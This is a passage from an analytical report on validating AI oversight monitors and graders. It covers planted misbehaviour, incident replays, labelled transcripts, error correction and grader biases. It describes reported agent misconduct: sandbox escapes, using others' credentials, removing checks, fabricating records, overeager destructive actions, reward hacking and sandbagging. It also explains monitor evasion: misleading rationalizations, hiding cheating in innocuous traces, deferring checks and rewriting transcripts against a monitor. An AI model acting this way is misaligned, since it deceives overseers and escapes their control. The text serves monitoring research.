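Testers can create examples of misbehaviour instead of searching for rare ones. They might write synthetic transcripts, instruct an agent to sabotage a task, or give an agent a task it can finish only by cheating. They then mix the resulting transcripts into ordinary traffic and count how many the monitor flags.

Planting cases of misbehaviour is an efficient way to test a monitor. If the monitor flags 180 of 200 planted cases, its recall on them is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 85% to 93%. Testers can produce those cases in days, and they know the correct verdicts without reading 10 million trajectories.

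The interval only accounts for chance variation in recall on cases like the planted ones, though, and real misbehaviour may look quite different. If half of the real cases resemble the planted ones, and the monitor catches 90% of those but only 20% of the rest, its true recall is 55%. Planting another 2,000 cases of the same kind would narrow the interval around 90% and make the developer more confident in an estimate that is too high.

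Testing a monitor on planted cases can overstate its recall. In Duzan and Stickland's results on everyday choices, the monitor's recall was nearly four times as high when models were told to act on a detail and conceal it as when the detail was only mentioned in passing.

Agents can also recognise a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that as models improve, they get better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed as tests. An environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. The GPT-6.2 card, as thezvi quotes it, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

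In a study that OpenAI describes, models that did a lot of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. This is the opposite of the common worry that models will behave better when they know they are being tested, so that tests produce too little misbehaviour. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in production, so the test was useful for ranking models even though its rates didn't carry over.

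Planted cases may also be useful for comparing monitors. If monitor A catches more of them than monitor B, it is probably the better monitor, even if neither would achieve the same recall on live traffic. This inference is weaker when the planted cases are all of one type, since B might be better at catching other types.

OpenAI makes artificial test cases more realistic in two ways. The first is to take a recorded session of real work and have a different model continue from a point in it. Another model simulates the tool responses, using a snapshot of the code repository and the recorded tool calls. The task is real, but an inconsistent response can still reveal that the tools are simulated.

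Developers can also have auditor agents search for misbehaviour. These agents change a task or its environment, watch how the model responds, and adapt their next attempt. OpenAI says this has found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks in their way, and making up replacement records without telling the user. It also says eliciting such failures lets it test whether its safeguards would detect them.

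Cases from auditor agents are probably better tests than scripted ones, because nobody told the model to misbehave or decided in advance how it would do so. But auditors can supply only the failures they manage to provoke, and their success rate isn't evidence of how often those failures happen in ordinary work.

### Replays of recorded incidents

Developers can test a current monitor on a real incident by giving it the recorded traces and actions and checking whether it raises an alert, and how soon. The test case is realistic because the misbehaviour actually happened. The agents' behaviour is already recorded, so it can't change in response to signs of a test.

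OpenAI tested a monitoring system by replaying the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of this result. NDTV Profit says a retrospective simulation doesn't show that the system would detect every similar incident in time.

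The bigger problem is that OpenAI expanded its monitoring partly in response to the incident. The people who improved the monitors knew what the agents had done, so even if they never tuned a prompt on the transcripts, they had good reason to make sure the new system would catch an agent leaving its sandbox. Passing this test is therefore only modest evidence that the monitor works, although a failure would be alarming.

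The replay includes about 1,300 transcripts, but for estimating recall on future incidents it is closer to one case than to 1,300. The agents were working together on the same evaluation, so a monitor that recognises what is happening in one transcript will probably recognise it in many others.

Replays also favour the monitor because a developer can only replay incidents that somebody discovered. Incidents that left no obvious trace and did no damage that anyone noticed are never replayed, and a monitor is most likely to miss these.

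The monitors' quick detection of the September 2026 escape is better evidence in this respect, because nobody had prepared the system for that case or knew the answer in advance. Developers can reproduce some of this advantage by reserving a few recorded incidents for the final test and not showing them to the people who write the monitor's prompts.

### Transcripts with human labels

A monitor can also be tested on agent transcripts that people have read and labelled, which fall between planted cases and full incidents. METR released a collection of these in 2025 called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts). It covers agents working on software and research tasks, with labels for behaviour that could spoil an evaluation, such as reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). METR prompted some of the agents to misbehave, and others did so unprompted.

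A test set with both prompted and natural cases lets testers check the main weakness of prompted cases, which is that a monitor may catch them more easily than natural ones. If a monitor catches 95% of the prompted cases and 60% of the natural ones, testers know not to rely on the first figure. They can also compare several monitors on the same transcripts without paying for new labels.

MALT is still a selected set, with far more misbehaviour than ordinary traffic, so testers can't use it to estimate precision on live traffic without adjusting for the base rate. Any such set can include only misbehaviour that its reviewers recognised, and if a monitor helped them find candidates, the set will favour monitors that work in a similar way. Such a set also becomes dated, so a monitor that does well on traces from 2025 models may do worse on Astra, whose traces contain less incriminating information.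 If the set is public, it may end up in the training data of models that developers later use as monitors.

### How OpenAI tests its own monitors

OpenAI combines several of these methods. Its October 2026 description lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people or models try to defeat the system. Diario TI reports that the company also uses synthetic transcripts.

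In these tests, monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those built on GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that part of Sol's advantage comes from a prompt it had optimised for Sol. To separate the prompt's effect from the model's, it would have to put the same effort into a prompt for each model. The detection rates are unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Sol monitors caught 95% of the cases or 50%.

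In March, OpenAI described a different kind of check, which compared the monitor's flags with employees' reports. It said the monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently, as well as behaviour they hadn't reported. This test is useful because the employees' cases came from real work and didn't depend on the monitor.

Checking a monitor against employee reports establishes more when there are more reports. If employees had reported 20 cases (an invented figure) and the monitor flagged all of them, its recall on cases of that kind could still be as low as about 86%. The kind of case matters more than the number. Employees tend to notice an agent that deletes their files or argues with them, which a monitor should also find easy to detect. They are much less likely to notice that an agent quietly changed a test result. If people and monitors both find the conspicuous cases,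 they could agree perfectly while both missing many inconspicuous ones.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an exercise that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, carried out inside OpenAI. The testers could read the code and the monitor's prompts, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They concentrated on how much of the agents' work the monitor covered and whether agents could disable or subvert it. Both questions are necessary, but answering them doesn't measure the monitor's recall on the traffic it reads.

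A monitor can't catch misbehaviour in traffic it doesn't read, so incomplete coverage lowers its overall recall. Constantin (2026) reports in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* that 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring. But the monitor skipped the points where an agent condensed its memory to make room for more work, which left about 10% of the eligible traffic unread from May to July. If misbehaviour was equally common in the unread traffic, a monitor with 90% recall on what it read would have caught about 80% of all misbehaviour.

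Misbehaviour may not have been equally common in work the monitor didn't check. The monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to its user, so an agent could have put off the check indefinitely by continuing to work. Constantin says the testers couldn't determine whether any agent had done so. Diario TI adds that two settings controlled by the client software switched off monitoring for new agents. Auditors who sample from the monitor's own records would never see this work, so they need to sample from a separate log of everything the agents did.

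### Precision and recall in system cards

OpenAI has published error rates for at least one earlier monitor. According to AEI, a US think tank, the GPT-5 system card reports 81% precision and 84% recall for the monitor for deceptive reasoning. The measured rate of deceptive reasoning was 4.8% of responses for o3 and 2.1% for GPT-5's reasoning version.

We can't compare a precision of 81% with the 0.9% in the example above without knowing the mix of test cases. If half of them had been deceptive, this precision and recall would imply a false positive rate of about 20%. That rate across all harmless responses is hard to reconcile with a total of 2.1%. Either far fewer than half of the test cases were deceptive, or the harmless ones were unusually difficult.

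Deceptive reasoning in one response out of 50 is far more common than an agent breaking out of its sandbox. At a 2% base rate, people can find dozens of real cases by labelling a few thousand random responses.

A developer can't assume that the 84% recall will hold for newer models, because recall depends on what the monitored model writes. The developer needs to measure it again for each new model, preferably on that model's own traces.

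### Correcting a reported rate for the grader's errors

Developers often report the share of responses that a grader flagged as if it were the share that contained misbehaviour. The two differ unless the grader's false alarms and misses cancel out. In 1978 the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for the same problem in medicine, where researchers estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

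Let π be the true rate and *q* the share that the grader flags. Sensitivity (Se) is another name for recall, and specificity (Sp) is the share of harmless cases that the grader leaves alone. Flags come from real cases that the grader catches and harmless cases that it gets wrong:

q = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

π = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

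If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 5% of responses, the true rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.77, or about 2.6%, just over half the flagged rate. In 10,000 responses, there would be about 260 real cases. The grader would flag 208 of them and 292 harmless responses, for a total of 500 flags.

The correction also affects comparisons between models. If the flag rate falls by a fifth, from 5% for an older model to 4% for a newer one, the corrected rate falls by half, from 2.6% to 1.3%. This holds only if the grader is equally accurate on both models. If its sensitivity dropped to 0.40 on the newer model, that model's corrected rate would be about 2.7%, slightly higher than the older model's.

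Small errors in specificity matter even more. Suppose the testers estimated the 0.97 from a sample in which the grader wrongly flagged nine of 300 harmless responses. The 95% interval for specificity runs from about 0.944 to 0.984. The formula gives a true rate of 4.3% if specificity is 0.984, but a negative number if it is 0.944, which means that false alarms alone could account for all the flags.

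The formula is therefore nearly useless for very rare misbehaviour. In the example with 10 million trajectories, a developer who thought the false positive rate was 0.09% when it was 0.1% would estimate about 1,200 bad trajectories instead of 100. Having people read the flagged trajectories is much better, because it at least gives a reliable count of the cases the monitor caught.

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is another way to combine many cheap verdicts from a grader with a few expensive ones from people. The grader labels all the traces, and people label a random sample of them. Researchers then measure the difference between the grader's rate and the people's rate on that sample, and use it to correct the grader's overall rate.

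Suppose a grader flags 3.2% of 100,000 traces. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 30 and human reviewers flag 27, so its rate is too high by 0.3 percentage points and the corrected estimate is 2.9%. If the grader and the reviewers agree on 24 of the flagged traces, the margin of error is about 0.6 points. The 1,000 human labels alone would give an estimate of 2.7%, with a margin of about 1 point. Reaching the smaller margin without the grader would take almost three times as many human labels.

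A poor grader can make the estimate worse. If it marked 52 traces in the sample and only 21 of them were among the 27 that people marked, the margin of error would grow to about 1.2 percentage points, and the researchers would do better to ignore the grader. Later versions of the method avoid this by giving the grader less weight when it doesn't help.

Unlike the Rogan–Gladen formula, this method does not assume that error rates from a test set still apply, because the human labels come from the traffic being studied. But the random sample must include some real cases. If 2% of responses contain deceptive reasoning, 1,000 labelled responses would include about 20 cases. If one trajectory in 100,000 contains misbehaviour, 1,000 labelled trajectories would have a 99% chance of including none, so there would be no real cases to use in correcting the grader's estimate.

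## How does one model go wrong when it judges another's reasoning?

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that a readable trace is only useful if a monitor can use it to detect dangerous behaviour. Recall and precision measure how often a monitor fails, but they don't explain why. The cause matters because different failures need different remedies, and some failures never show up in the tests developers use to measure error rates. Several of the best experiments used models that judge answers, code or actions, so their results may not fully apply to graders of reasoning traces.

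### Accepting the model's own justification

In the time-zone example, the agent wrote that it could just set the failing test to passed. Suppose it had written instead: "This test is unreliable and the team already knows about it, so I'll record it as passed to keep the summary useful." The edit would be the same, but a monitor that accepted the explanation might score it 20 instead of 91.

Arnav, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Red-Handed*, told a strong model to carry out a harmful side task while it solved a coding problem, and had a weaker model monitor it. A monitor that read the reasoning did better than one that saw only the output when the sabotage was hard to detect from the output alone. It did worse when the sabotage was obvious, because the reasoning could contain misleading rationalizations.

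Their remedy was to score the reasoning and the actions separately and take a weighted average. If the faked test scored 90 on the action and 20 on the reasoning, equal weights would give 55, which is high enough to be flagged at a threshold of 50. A monitor that read both together might let the explanation pull the whole score down to 20. The weighted-average monitor beat both other monitors on every model and task they tested, and detected subtle deception at about twice the rate of the action-only monitor.

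*Gaming the Judge* (2026) isolates the effect of an agent's written reasoning on the model judging it. The researchers collected 800 records of agents doing tasks on websites, then had a model rewrite the reasoning while leaving every action and screenshot unchanged. Nine models judged whether the agent had completed its task. In one record, an agent booking a trip clicks on 31 March although the user asked for 30 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the original record a failure. In the rewritten version, the agent still clicks on 31 March but claims that the site confirmed the right date, and Gemini judged the task a success.

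Invented claims of progress had the largest effect, raising the share of failed tasks that GPT-4o judged successful from about 29% to 56%. A more confident tone with no new claims typically added 5 to 10 percentage points. Most of the judges had done about equally well on the original records, so an ordinary test wouldn't have shown which were easiest to mislead.

Warning the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning cut the increase from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. But the more resistant judges also rejected more work that agents had completed. Strong warnings, or removing the reasoning, lowered recall on successful tasks by 10 to 20 points. The paper suggests that these measures mostly made the judges stricter without making them better at telling real progress from fake. In a misbehaviour monitor, the same strictness would cause more false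 alarms.

In both experiments, the researchers had asked for the sabotage or the misleading text. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) obtained rationalizations without asking for them. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, towards behaviour such as complying with harmful requests or preferring immediate rewards, then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the model broke the principles more often, and its justifications became more strained. In one trace, the model argued that a racist essay would benefit society because the anger it caused would lead people to combat racism.

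Howe and Carroll then used the original Llama model as a monitor. They counted the cases where it spotted a violation from the answer alone but approved the same answer after reading the trace. The number rose during training on all five tasks. Part of the rise may be due to there being more violations to miss, and the count leaves out cases where the trace helped the monitor. The experiment is good evidence that a justification can make a monitor reverse a correct verdict, but it doesn't show whether reading traces does more harm than good overall. The Mythos 5 incident at Anthropic, where the monitor flagged far fewer actions when it could read the trace, may be the same failure in live use.

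Developers can also withhold the agent's justification from the model that judges it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which classifiers approve or block actions in place of the user. According to besthub.dev's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?*, the classifier sees the user's message and the proposed command, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This prevents the explanations from persuading the classifier, but it also hides any written plan to cheat. Scoring the reasoning and the actions separately keeps that evidence, so it seems the better choice when a developer can run both evaluations.

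### Going easy on its own work

Models also tend to favour text they wrote. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, which showed that GPT-4 could recognise its own output and linked this ability to a preference for that output. Later work attributed the preference to familiarity, because models give higher scores to text that is predictable to them. The preference can also be harmless, since a strong model's own answers may really be better.

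Khullar and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by keeping the action fixed and changing only how they presented it to the monitor. In the neutral version, the action appeared in a new conversation as material from the user. In the self-review versions, the model rated the action either in the same response that contained it or in its next turn. They tested ten models, mostly on code and on actions such as sending email, so the study isn't direct evidence about how models grade reasoning traces.

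For some of the code, a test suite showed which patches (proposed changes) worked. The AUROC was 0.99 in the neutral version, meaning that a working patch outscored a broken one in about 99% of random pairs. It fell to 0.89 when the model rated its own patch in the same response and to 0.92 when it did so in the next turn. The drop came mostly from generous ratings for broken patches, which a reviewer most needs to catch.

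Some individual ratings changed much more. In a simulation of company email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the format implied that it had disclosed them itself. In another setting, self-review made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in the repository.

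Simply telling a monitor that it had written the code typically changed its score by less than half a point out of ten. The bias appeared when the code was part of the monitor's own earlier output. Letting the monitor reason at greater length didn't reliably reduce it.

A fixed test set can hide this bias almost completely. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in the self-review formats, the AUROC was 0.99. A developer who validated a self-review prompt on another model's code would expect far better results than the monitor would achieve on its own code. Copying the transcript into a new conversation before asking for a verdict removes most of the bias, and a monitor that runs separately from the agent does this by design.

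A separate monitor may still favour models that resemble it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), 9 judge models marked answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

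One study measured the similarity of two models with a version of Cohen's kappa that uses the probability each model gives to each option and adjusts for both models' accuracy. After controlling for the accuracy of the model being marked, all nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. "Favouritism" may be a misleading word for this, because a judge with no answer key has to rely on its own knowledge and will accept a wrong answer if it has learned the same wrong fact as the model it is marking.

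### Making the same mistakes as other models

Using a different model as the judge doesn't help much if both models tend to be wrong about the same things. Most measurements of this overlap come from models that answer questions or compare responses, and there is much less evidence about models that grade reasoning traces.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

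For example, if two independent judges are each wrong on 8% of pairs, both are wrong on 0.64%. With an error correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8%:

0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 0.048

When one judge is wrong, the other is then also wrong about 60% of the time, instead of 8%.

Choosing a frontier judge from another company didn't reduce the overlap in errors. The average error correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, found more overlap between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Like Goel and colleagues, it found that more capable models share more of their errors. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of frontier and small open-weight judges were nearly uncorrelated (0.07), but the small judges were right on only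 about two thirds of pairs.

Some of the shared errors may be errors in the labels. When a label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer is counted as mistaken, and this matters most for judges that make few real mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels at random barely changed the correlation, but they report figures only for the ten weaker judges, which were already wrong on more than a third of pairs. The 0.56 for the frontier judges could therefore be somewhat too high.

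Chat models also share errors with other kinds of judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and the judges agreed with each other more than with the reference labels. Agreement between two graders is therefore weak evidence that either is right. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

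The closest evidence on whether graders of reasoning traces share weaknesses comes from Duzan and Stickland, whose five monitors together missed most implicit influences. A human reader also missed most of them, so evidence missing from the traces probably explains the result better than shared weaknesses do. A developer can measure how much its own graders' errors overlap by running them on the same human-labelled traces and counting how often they are wrong on the same trace.

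### Reacting to the wording of the question

Young's classifiers defined acknowledging a hint differently, and which was more lenient depended on the type of hint. When the hint was an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, Sonnet classified 36% of traces as faithful and search-and-vote classified 69% as faithful. When the hint was in a question's metadata, the figures were 70% for Sonnet and 60% for search-and-vote. In one metadata trace, the model wrote that an answer fitted "the expected format". Sonnet counted this as a reference to the metadata, but the phrase search found none of its keywords.

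A developer therefore couldn't reconcile the two classifiers by making one of them uniformly stricter. For another type of hint, the two rates were almost equal, at 81% and 78%, yet the classifiers disagreed on 543 of 2,829 traces (19%).

A vague question can also make a capable grader perform poorly. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) showed nine models short sessions in which an assistant tells a customer a piece of personal information, and asked whether the assistant had leaked another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case, but the models averaged only 60.9% balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of leaks and the share of clean sessions they judged correctly), compared with 50% for guessing.

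Telling the models to check whether the value was the right kind for the field raised their average balanced accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%. Simply flagging more sessions would have left balanced accuracy unchanged. In a control where leaks and clean sessions looked alike, the models stayed at about 50%. The sessions weren't reasoning traces. The newest models tested were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so newer graders may need less guidance.

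*C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge reasoning traces, found that the models' ranking changed with the task. A developer who chose a grader for detecting bad steps might find it worse than others at judging whether a trace was complete.

The right threshold also depends on the prompt. In Khullar and colleagues' tests, the self-review format lowered risk ratings for the same actions, so a threshold chosen with the neutral format would miss more of those actions in self-review. The exact cut-off sometimes matters less. Howe and Carroll's grader and a person gave the same score from 1 to 5 on only 27 of 50 traces, but their scores were within one point on 46. Agreement was similar whether a score of 3 counted as biased reasoning (kappa of 0.80) or genuine reasoning (0.86).

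To fix this, developers should settle the definition with human readers before choosing a prompt, then try several wordings on the same labelled traces. If the reported rate changes a lot between reasonable wordings, they should publish the range, as Young recommends.

### Judging from part of the record

A grader can miss a decisive step because the text it receives leaves that step out. For longer traces, *Lie to Me* gave Sonnet only 8,000 characters, taken from the beginning and end, so Sonnet could not find a hint mentioned only in the middle.

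A grader that is given the whole trace can still fail to find the faulty step. *C2-Faith* found that judges had substantially more trouble locating a faulty step than detecting that a trace contained one. They also consistently overrated the completeness of traces with missing steps. When a grader doesn't correctly identify the step that caused a flag, a human reviewer has to search the trace for it, which slows review even when the flag is correct.

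Longer histories can also hide misbehaviour that an agent spreads over many small actions. Xu describes a 2026 study by Hills and colleagues of attacks spread over several code changes. A monitor that tracked suspicious links between the changes did substantially better than monitors that were just given more of the history. In an ensemble, it cut the share of gradual attacks that went undetected from 93% to 47%. This suggests a monitor needs a running record of what looked suspicious earlier, and that a larger context window may not be enough.

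The information a monitor lacks is often what the user allowed. Deleting a branch of a code repository is routine if the user asked for it but damaging otherwise. Anthropic's internal log of such incidents includes one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches. In others, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to run migrations on a production database. The company calls these actions overeager because the agent took initiative in a way the user didn't intend. A monitor looking for malicious plans could easily miss them, because the agent may sincerely describe its actions as helpful.

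gu-log (2026), a technology site, summarises Anthropic's tests of the auto-mode classifiers on such cases. A fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, and a second stage that reasons about the flagged ones brought this down to 0.4%. But the share of real overeager actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, because the second stage can clear a correct flag but can't recover an action that the first stage let through.

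The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 overeager actions, about nine of which got through, so the 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The pipeline missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data. Stealing data and exceeding permission are different problems, but the gap between the miss rates is a reason not to use results on synthetic theft to predict how well the classifiers catch overeager actions.

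For some questions, no grader can succeed with a single record. If an assistant gives a customer a plausible delivery address, the text doesn't show whose address it is. Xu expresses this as an upper limit on balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when clean and leaking sessions produce the same distribution of records, and 1 when they never produce the same record. At 0, even a perfect grader can only guess whether a session leaked. Graders face the same difficulty in judging whether a model behaves differently when it thinks someone is watching, because they need to compare two runs.

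Asking the graders to imagine a second run didn't help, and they scored 50.4%. Giving them the customer's true stored value without telling them how to use it raised the score to 68.2%. With the value and an explicit rule for comparing it, all six models tested scored 100%. The graders scored 90.0% in a more realistic version, where the request was rerun after the other customers' data was changed and they were told how to compare the results.

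Comparing only the requested field across two runs caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but just 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response. Comparing the whole response caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but it also flagged 75.7% of clean sessions, because harmless wording varies from run to run. A developer with two runs therefore still has to choose where to look for a leak.

Graders can also miss patterns that span many cases. Two frontier models approved all 40 scenarios in an earlier version of Xu's benchmark. A simple count then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, which gave away the answer. Xu had to drop three of the study's main claims. People might also miss such a pattern if they read each scenario separately, so developers should check a test set with statistics as well as with human readers.

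### When the grader is weaker than the model

Developers often use smaller models as monitors because they are cheaper and faster. Howe and Carroll tested a larger one by replacing the Llama monitor with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which reasons before it gives a verdict. The misleading traces then fooled the monitor in only 0 to 2 of about 60 cases at every stage of training. Howe and Carroll had also tried using Llama to grade whether the reasoning was biased, and they disagreed with a large proportion of its verdicts.

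Passing only difficult cases to the larger model saves compute, but it may not be enough to get this benefit. If the small monitor wrongly accepts a justification, it won't escalate the case, and the larger model will never review it. The larger model could catch some of these errors by also reviewing a random sample of cleared cases, like the one OpenAI takes after its probes.

The monitored model in this experiment was also small, so finding a stronger monitor was easy. Developers of frontier models may not have one. OpenAI can monitor its agents with one of its strongest models, but that model may be no more capable than the agents.

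A grader's accuracy depends on more than its general capability. Xu found no clear relation between the nine models' general ability and how much of the available evidence they failed to use, although with so few models only a very strong relation would show up. A clearer instruction recovered 61% of the lost accuracy in the easiest version, so a developer should probably improve the instruction before paying for a larger grader.

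Letting the same grader think for longer helps up to a point. In *Gaming the Judge*, a larger thinking budget cut the effect of invented progress on Claude Sonnet 4 by about two fifths and the effect of a confident tone by about half, but going beyond a moderate budget brought diminishing or inconsistent benefits. Some of the judges' errors came from failing to check a claim against an action they could see, so requiring the grader to cite the action that supports each claim might help more than letting it think for longer.

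### Carrying old results over to a new model

A developer might validate a monitor once and keep relying on the results after replacing the monitor or the model it watches. There is little direct research on how quickly validation results go out of date, but other experiments show how this can happen.

Changing the grader between two evaluations can make a model seem more or less faithful when its behaviour has not changed. On Young's traces, switching from search-and-vote to Sonnet would lower the faithfulness rate of the model Step-3.5-Flash from 96% to 75% and raise that of OLMo-3.1-32B from 72% to 81%.

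Recall also depends on the model being monitored. Howe and Carroll used the same monitor throughout, but the traces misled it more often as the monitored model's training continued. OpenAI reported a drop in monitorability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, which is a reason to expect similar problems between commercial releases. Training a monitor on known misbehaviour may not solve this, since *AutoMonitor-Bench* found systematic failures to generalise in its fine-tuned monitors.

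If only the grader changes, the developer can run the old and new graders on the same human-labelled traces. If the monitored model changes, people need to label some of the new model's traces. At five minutes each, 200 traces would take one person about 17 hours, which is little work for a major release. If both change at once, the developer should also run the old grader on the new traces, or it can't tell which change affected the flag rate.

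### Which failures would human labels expose?

The table assumes that people label a fixed set of traces once and that the developer compares a grader's verdicts with theirs.

| Failure | Would the test set expose it? | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the model's justification | Sometimes | Bad actions with persuasive explanations, and readers who check the actions themselves |
| Going easy on its own work | Usually not | The grader's own output, in the format used live |
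| Making the same mistakes as other models | Yes, where people don't share the mistake | Verdicts from every grader on the same traces |
| Reacting to the wording of the question | Yes | Several prompts and thresholds, and a definition that the readers agree on |
| Judging from part of the record | Not if people see only what the grader sees | Readers with the full record, the user's instructions and, for some questions, a second run |
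| Being weaker than the monitored model | Only where people can follow the reasoning | Outcomes that testers can verify without relying on the trace |
| Carrying old results over to a new grader | Yes | A rerun of the new grader on the old labels |
| Carrying old results over to a new monitored model | No | New traces from that model, with new labels |

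## What happens when a grader's verdicts feed back into training?

Developers can use graders to train models as well as to monitor them. If a grader reads the reasoning trace and its verdict affects the model's reward, training favours traces that satisfy the grader, whether or not the model behaves better. Error rates measured before such training no longer apply after it, even if the grader hasn't changed.

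### How a penalty can hide cheating

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes whatever it did in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose the coding agent in the time-zone example earns 10 points if the tests pass and loses 8 if a grader flags its trace for cheating. With invented probabilities, its options look like this:

| What the agent does | Tests pass | Grader flags the trace | Average reward |
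|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tries to fix the bug | 40% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Fakes the result and writes that it is doing so | 100% | 90% | 2.8 |
| Fakes the result and writes about something else | 100% | 5% | 9.6 |

Without the penalty, both kinds of faking earn 10 points, more than honest work. The penalty makes open faking score lower than honest work, so training discourages it. This is an improvement as long as the agent never fakes a result without mentioning it. If it ever does, even by chance, training strongly reinforces that behavior, whether or not the agent planned to deceive anyone.

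Suppose the agent cheats in 200 of 1,000 runs before the penalty, and admits it in 190 of those traces. At the rates in the table, the grader flags about 171 of the 200, a recall of 86%. After training, the agent cheats in 120 runs and admits it in only 6, so the grader flags about 11, a recall of 9%. Cheating has fallen by 40%, but flags have fallen by 94%. People who reread the traces might well agree with the grader, because few of the traces still contain admissions. To find the other cheating runs, they would have to check what the agent did, for example by rerunning the tests on a clean copy.

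### The experiment with "bad thoughts"

Baker's team at OpenAI published the first demonstration in March 2025. They began by comparing two monitors on the same training run, one that saw only the model's actions and one that also saw its chain of thought. According to OpenAI, the monitor that saw the chain of thought was far more effective, and the action-only monitor caught almost nothing that the other missed. The comparison counts only hacks that at least one monitor caught, so it shows which monitor was better but not what share of all hacks either one caught.

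The team then lowered the agent's reward whenever its trace triggered the monitor, and compared this agent with one trained without the penalty. The penalised agent cheated less often and solved more tasks honestly, but the monitor caught almost none of its remaining cheating.

In one example, the penalised agent's trace begins "Nothing problematic here" and discusses at length why a counter might have the wrong value. The agent then replaces the test's check of that counter with a line that does nothing, so the test passes whatever the code does. Someone who read only the trace would probably take it for ordinary debugging.

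In this part of the experiment, the monitor saw the trace but not the actions, because the team wanted to study pressure on the trace by itself. A monitor that also read the code would have had a good chance of noticing the missing check. The result shows that a penalty can make traces uninformative, but not that the agent could have fooled a monitor that saw both the trace and the actions. A penalty based on both might favour edits that look innocent, but this experiment didn't test that.

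OpenAI found that light pressure on traces could produce more capable and better-aligned models, but warned that developers would struggle to tell when a model had started hiding its intent. It also suggested that companies wanting to show users presentable reasoning could have a separate model summarise or clean up the trace, and leave the original alone.

A later test suggests how much trial and error it takes to get past a monitor. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it had its model Claude Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of reward hacks that a training monitor reliably detected. When the model had one attempt at each transcript, every hack still scored high enough to count as a severe issue. About 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold when the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically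 hard on the monitor because the company doesn't train against it. Training against the monitor would give a model far more than 50 attempts, though probably without showing it the monitor's reasoning.

Traces can also become misleading when no grader penalises them. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, told models about flaws in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit the flaws. The models learned to do so anyway during reinforcement learning. One run used a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its original outputs. In that run, the model exploited the flaws while writing reasoning that didn't match its actions. In a run without the penalty, the reasoning did match. The penalty may have kept the wording of the trace close to the original while the reward changed the actions, but with only two runs to compare, the difference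 could have another cause.

### Graders that saw traces by accident

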